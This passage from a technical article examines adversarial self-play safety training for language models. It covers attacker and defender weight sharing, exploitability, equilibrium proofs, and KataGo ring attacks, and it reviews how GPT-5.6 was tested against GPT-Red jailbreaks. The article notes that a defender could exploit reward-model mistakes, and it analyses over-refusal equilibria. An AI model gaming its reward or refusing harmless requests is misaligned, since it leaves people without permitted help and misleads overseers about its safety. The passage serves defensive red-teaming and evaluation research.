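Two separate models would receive the same pushes. The difference is that with shared weights, training one role also changes the other. Suppose the developers update only the defender, with step size η. Against a fixed copy of the old defender, the attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

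η(g_A · g_D)

If this product is negative, improving the defender weakens the attacker, even though the attacker has not trained. If the roles have separate weights, the product is zero because each role's gradient affects only that role's weights.

La Malfa and colleagues define the two objectives as exact opposites, which would make their full gradients always cancel. Holding the opponent fixed, as above, avoids this problem. They conclude that the shared model settles into a compromise that is poor at both roles, but the algebra doesn't prove that, because the product of the two gradients could be negative, positive or close to zero. Developers can measure this product during training, and a value that stays negative would be a sign of harmful coupling.

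Their remedy is to freeze the original model and train a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, at most about 3% of the model's total here. They compared this method with Self-RedTeam, which updates all the weights of a single model. Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies:

| Attacker and target | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
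| Shared weights against the original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter against the original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights against the separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter against the shared-weight defender | 17% | 18% |

The gaps against the original model are 17 and 15 points, nearly three times their standard errors, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them. But the separate-adapter attackers also wrote longer prompts, averaging 233 and 251 tokens compared with 59 and 90. La Malfa and colleagues think the length and more varied wording contributed to the attackers' success.

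Which defender did better depended on model size. At 3B, the separate-adapter defender did better on all seven tests of harmful requests. At 14B, the shared-weight defender did better on five of the seven. For example, its attack success rate was 66.1% on WildJailbreak and 5.6% on HarmBench, compared with 70.6% and 9.3% for the separate-adapter defender. The adapters were sometimes unstable, and in some failed runs the model produced only strings of exclamation marks.

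Wang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for sharing. When they split Safety Self-Play into two models that still trained against each other, the average ASR rose from 2.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.3% to 8.0% for Mistral-8B, and also for the other two models they tested. Sharing may help because a model that learns to write attacks also learns to recognise them. If so, sharing could weaken the attacker and still help the defender, which would fit both studies.

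Neither comparison isolates the effect of sharing. La Malfa and colleagues both separated the roles and changed the number of trainable weights, and Wang and colleagues doubled the number of models. A fairer test would freeze the same original model in both groups, then train one adapter for both roles in one group and a separate adapter for each role in the other, with the same total number of trainable weights in each group.

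## Does a quiet end to training mean that the defender is robust?

Near the end of a run, the attack success rate (ASR) may be low and the mix of tactics may stop changing. This may mean that the two sides have reached equilibrium, or that the attacker has stopped searching because it has collapsed onto one tactic or wins too rarely to learn. The training log can look the same in both cases.

Suppose that in the three-tactic game with one guard, the attacker only ever tries role-play and the defender always guards against it. The ASR stays at 10% and neither side changes. This isn't an equilibrium, because ciphers would succeed 70% of the time. But an attacker that never writes one can't learn that.

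### Exploitability and failed attacks

Exploitability measures how much a best response could gain against a fixed policy, compared with equilibrium play. If v is the ASR at equilibrium, then for a defender D

exploitability = (maximum of ASR(a, D) over all attackers a) − v

In the three-tactic game, v is 50%. The defender that always guards against role-play has a worst-case ASR of 70%, so its exploitability is 70 − 50 = 20 points, even though only 10% of attacks on it succeeded in training. A defender that spreads its guard evenly has an exploitability of zero, but attacks on it still succeed half the time. Zero exploitability means only that no other defender in the game has a better worst case, so the worst-case ASR matters more for safety.

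Finding the exact maximum requires working through every possible course of play, which is impossible in a large game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimate converges to the true value. Wang and colleagues report that in Go, the method beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search, and in 65% when the copy searched 800 positions per move.

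A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, because it is one of many attackers in the formula. If it succeeds 70% of the time, the worst-case ASR is at least 70%, apart from sampling error. If it fails, a different attacker might still succeed. In the three-tactic game, a new attacker that also settled on role-play would succeed 10% of the time, which is 60 points below the worst case. More attempts by the same attacker wouldn't correct this. If an attacker fails in all of 300 independent attempts, developers can be 95% confident that its ASR is below about 1%, but they have learned nothing about an attacker that uses ciphers.

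### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender in Self-RedTeam's game is safe at a Nash equilibrium. They assume that the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, and that the defender can always refuse and receive 0. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would give the defender a reward of −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward can't be higher than −1. But the defender could refuse every prompt and get 0. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at equilibrium.

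This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. If replies vary, the guarantee covers only their average reward. For example, a defender might answer a prompt helpfully and safely half the time, earning 1, and harmfully the other half, earning −1, for an average of 0. If the attacker already keeps the defender's average reward at 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one. As long as the attacker doesn't send it, the defender loses no reward for its harmful replies either. The pair can therefore be in equilibrium even though the defender would answer that prompt harmfully half the time.

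Wen and colleagues' theorem for MAGIC, described earlier, closes this gap by using a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, that also covers prompts the attacker never sends. The half-harmful defender isn't at that equilibrium, because it would earn 1 instead of 0 by always answering helpfully.

Both theorems describe an equilibrium but don't guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In both, "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so a defender could satisfy either theorem by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

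MAGIC's own tests show that a defender can be far from safe against new attackers even after training levels off. The trained attacker succeeded only 9.0% of the time against the defender it trained with. Wen and colleagues then attacked that defender with other automated methods. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 54.7% of harmful requests, compared with 75.0% for the original model. In conversations of several turns, at least one of ten attack strategies worked on 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model. These results aren't directly comparable with the 9.0%, because the tests used different requests and allowed more attempts, and the theorem doesn't cover conversations.

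### Can a defender that always refuses be at equilibrium?

La Malfa and colleagues object that the equilibrium in Self-RedTeam's theorem may be useless. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply earns the defender more than 0. Always refusing, which earns 0 on every prompt, is then a best response. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts either, so the two are in equilibrium.

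The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender that refuses malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as possible. The two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which this attacker never sends, so both earn the same reward, and the reward does not steer training toward the ideal one.

Liu and colleagues reply that their full game excludes this solution because its rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests and require that the attacker remain able to write them. A defender that always refuses breaks the rules, so it can't be part of an equilibrium. They add that the original proof still applies unchanged. However, the proof needs a repair, because it relied on the defender being able to refuse everything as a safe alternative. It works again if some permitted defender can answer every harmless request and never give a harmful reply.

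In training, rewards replace these rules. Let h be the reward for a harmless reply and f the reward for a correct decision about refusing. Answering a harmless request earns h + f and refusing it earns h − f, so a defender that refuses everything gives up 2f on every harmless request. Half of Self-RedTeam's training requests are harmless, so a defender that can recognise even some of them earns more reward by answering those.

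The rewards don't fully prevent over-refusal. Suppose h and f are equal, and the defender thinks a request has probability q of being harmful. If a full answer to a harmful request earns −(h + f), answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when q is below one third. The best policy therefore refuses many requests that are probably harmless. MAGIC's equilibrium also rules out blanket refusal, because its defender must respond optimally to harmless prompts too, but the same trade-off applies to ambiguous prompts.

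La Malfa and colleagues' measurements suggest that training doesn't produce blanket refusal. Three Self-RedTeam defenders answered at least 99% of harmless requests written to look like attacks. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe, they answered 89% to 97%, about two or three percentage points less than the original models. The objection is right about the theorem alone, but the extra rewards largely resolve it. A more serious weakness is that training isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

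### Go programs that seemed to have no weaknesses left

Go is a good test of whether a quiet end to training means that the defender is robust, because self-play had already made KataGo far stronger than any human. KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 GPU-days, yet Wang and colleagues found weaknesses that, as far as they knew, no one had exploited before.

They trained their attackers by what they call victim-play, in which the attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network during its search but couldn't see the weights. A new attacker would lose almost every game to the full program, so it began against early KataGo checkpoints that used no search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later checkpoint or one that searched more.

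The attacker that exploited premature passes was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the one that captured large rings of stones was trained with 14%. The ring attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't fall until one move before it lost the ring.

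Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Testing these independently trained programs against each other might have missed the problem, because ordinary strong players don't use the ring attack.

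KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer network that searched 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with later networks and also ran nine rounds of their own. In each, they trained the defender until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the new defender. About 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

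| Defender | Attacker | Positions the defender searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
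| After nine rounds | New attacker from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 positions per move, so every row describes a superhuman program. More search helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the retrained ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Changing the network design didn't remove the weakness. A program built on a vision transformer, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack.

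The nine-round experiment shows why results within a run can't establish whether a defender is robust. With modest search, each defender usually beat all earlier attackers, and attackers did much better against older defenders than against newer ones, so the cross-play matrix looked like a healthy arms race. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The new attacker had never played the intermediate defenders and used less than 5% of the final defender's training compute, but it won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 positions per move.

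In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did poorly against the defender it was training to beat. The ninth-round attacker, which trained for longer, could beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had become stuck. Someone who had stopped training after one of those earlier rounds might have wrongly concluded that the defender was robust.

The new attacker's 4% win rate when the defender searched 4,096 positions would also have been misleading, because the ninth-round attacker won 42% of games even when the defender searched 16 times as many. A new attacker isn't always the strongest, so a test needs attackers with different starting points.

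### GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red, its self-play attacker, to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then tested the finished model with attacks from sources that were related to its training in quite different ways.

| Test | GPT-5.6's result | Who or what wrote the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks in scenarios from a 2025 competition | ASR below 4% | GPT-Red, with access to the model under test |
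| Imitated-reasoning attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | A related OpenAI attacker that specialised in them |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and a whole domain | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% | GPT-Red, at least for the held-out attacks |
| Saved attacks from the 2025 competition | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error | People |

The figure of less than 4% comes from a test that was demanding in some respects. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing the model's responses, and the model ran without the additional safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. The scenarios had not appeared in training, but GPT-5.6 had already learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The defender had therefore learned last, as in the Go matches where each new defender easily beat the previous attacker. In Go,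 further attacker training often reversed that advantage, but Wallace and colleagues report no test in which an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6.

Many attempts can also give an attacker a high chance of success even when the ASR per attempt is low. At 4%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. Real attempts on the same task aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

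GPT-5.1 is several versions older than GPT-5.6, so other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement from 5.2% to 95.9%. In a closer comparison, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which is four months older, on a direct prompt injection benchmark (The Hacker News, 2026). Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks in Wallace and colleagues' main comparison came from OpenAI's attackers, and the sixth was Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game.

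The range of 50% to 89% is the best evidence of remaining weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. On the hardest of these sets, the model may have failed almost half the time. The held-out attacks were unusually strong, and grading errors account for some failures, so these results don't describe everyday use. But they do show that the figure below 4% doesn't represent attacks in general.

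The perfect score against human attacks has the opposite problem because, although those attacks didn't come from GPT-Red, people wrote them in 2025 and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on saved attacks no longer distinguishes a strong defender from a very strong one.

### What a convincing final test includes

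A convincing test starts by freezing the defender and training new attackers against it. At least one should start from a model that took no part in the run, and another from the run's last attacker, because each may find weaknesses the other misses. If a new attacker never wins, it may need to train against earlier defenders first, as Wang and colleagues' attackers did. Developers should also run the same procedure on an older defender with known weaknesses. If the attacker can't break that one either, it probably failed against the new defender because the search was poor.

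Researchers should report the search budget beside the result, including training compute, queries to the defender and attempts per task. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. A plot of ASR against compute would be even more informative, because if ASR is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably find more successful attacks.

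Developers should give attackers a generous compute budget. Over Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, though the attackers' total was still small compared with the compute used for KataGo's original training. A result such as "no attacker succeeded in more than 2% of attempts after using 10% of the defender's training compute" is a limited claim, but other researchers can check it and try to beat it.

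The tasks should be new to both the attacker and the defender, with different tools and kinds of request, not just new wording. A judge that wasn't used in training should score the replies, and people should check a sample. Developers should then rerun the most successful attacks.

Usefulness needs a separate test on the same frozen defender. Wang and colleagues tested their patch against premature passing by playing the patched KataGo against the original. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 with search, so the patch weakened it only a little. The equivalent for a language model is the over-refusal test described earlier, together with the share of tasks the model finishes while under attack. Wallace and colleagues say they measure over-refusal for GPT-5.6 but give no figures, so their paper doesn't show how much, if at all, the added resistance reduced the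 model's usefulness.
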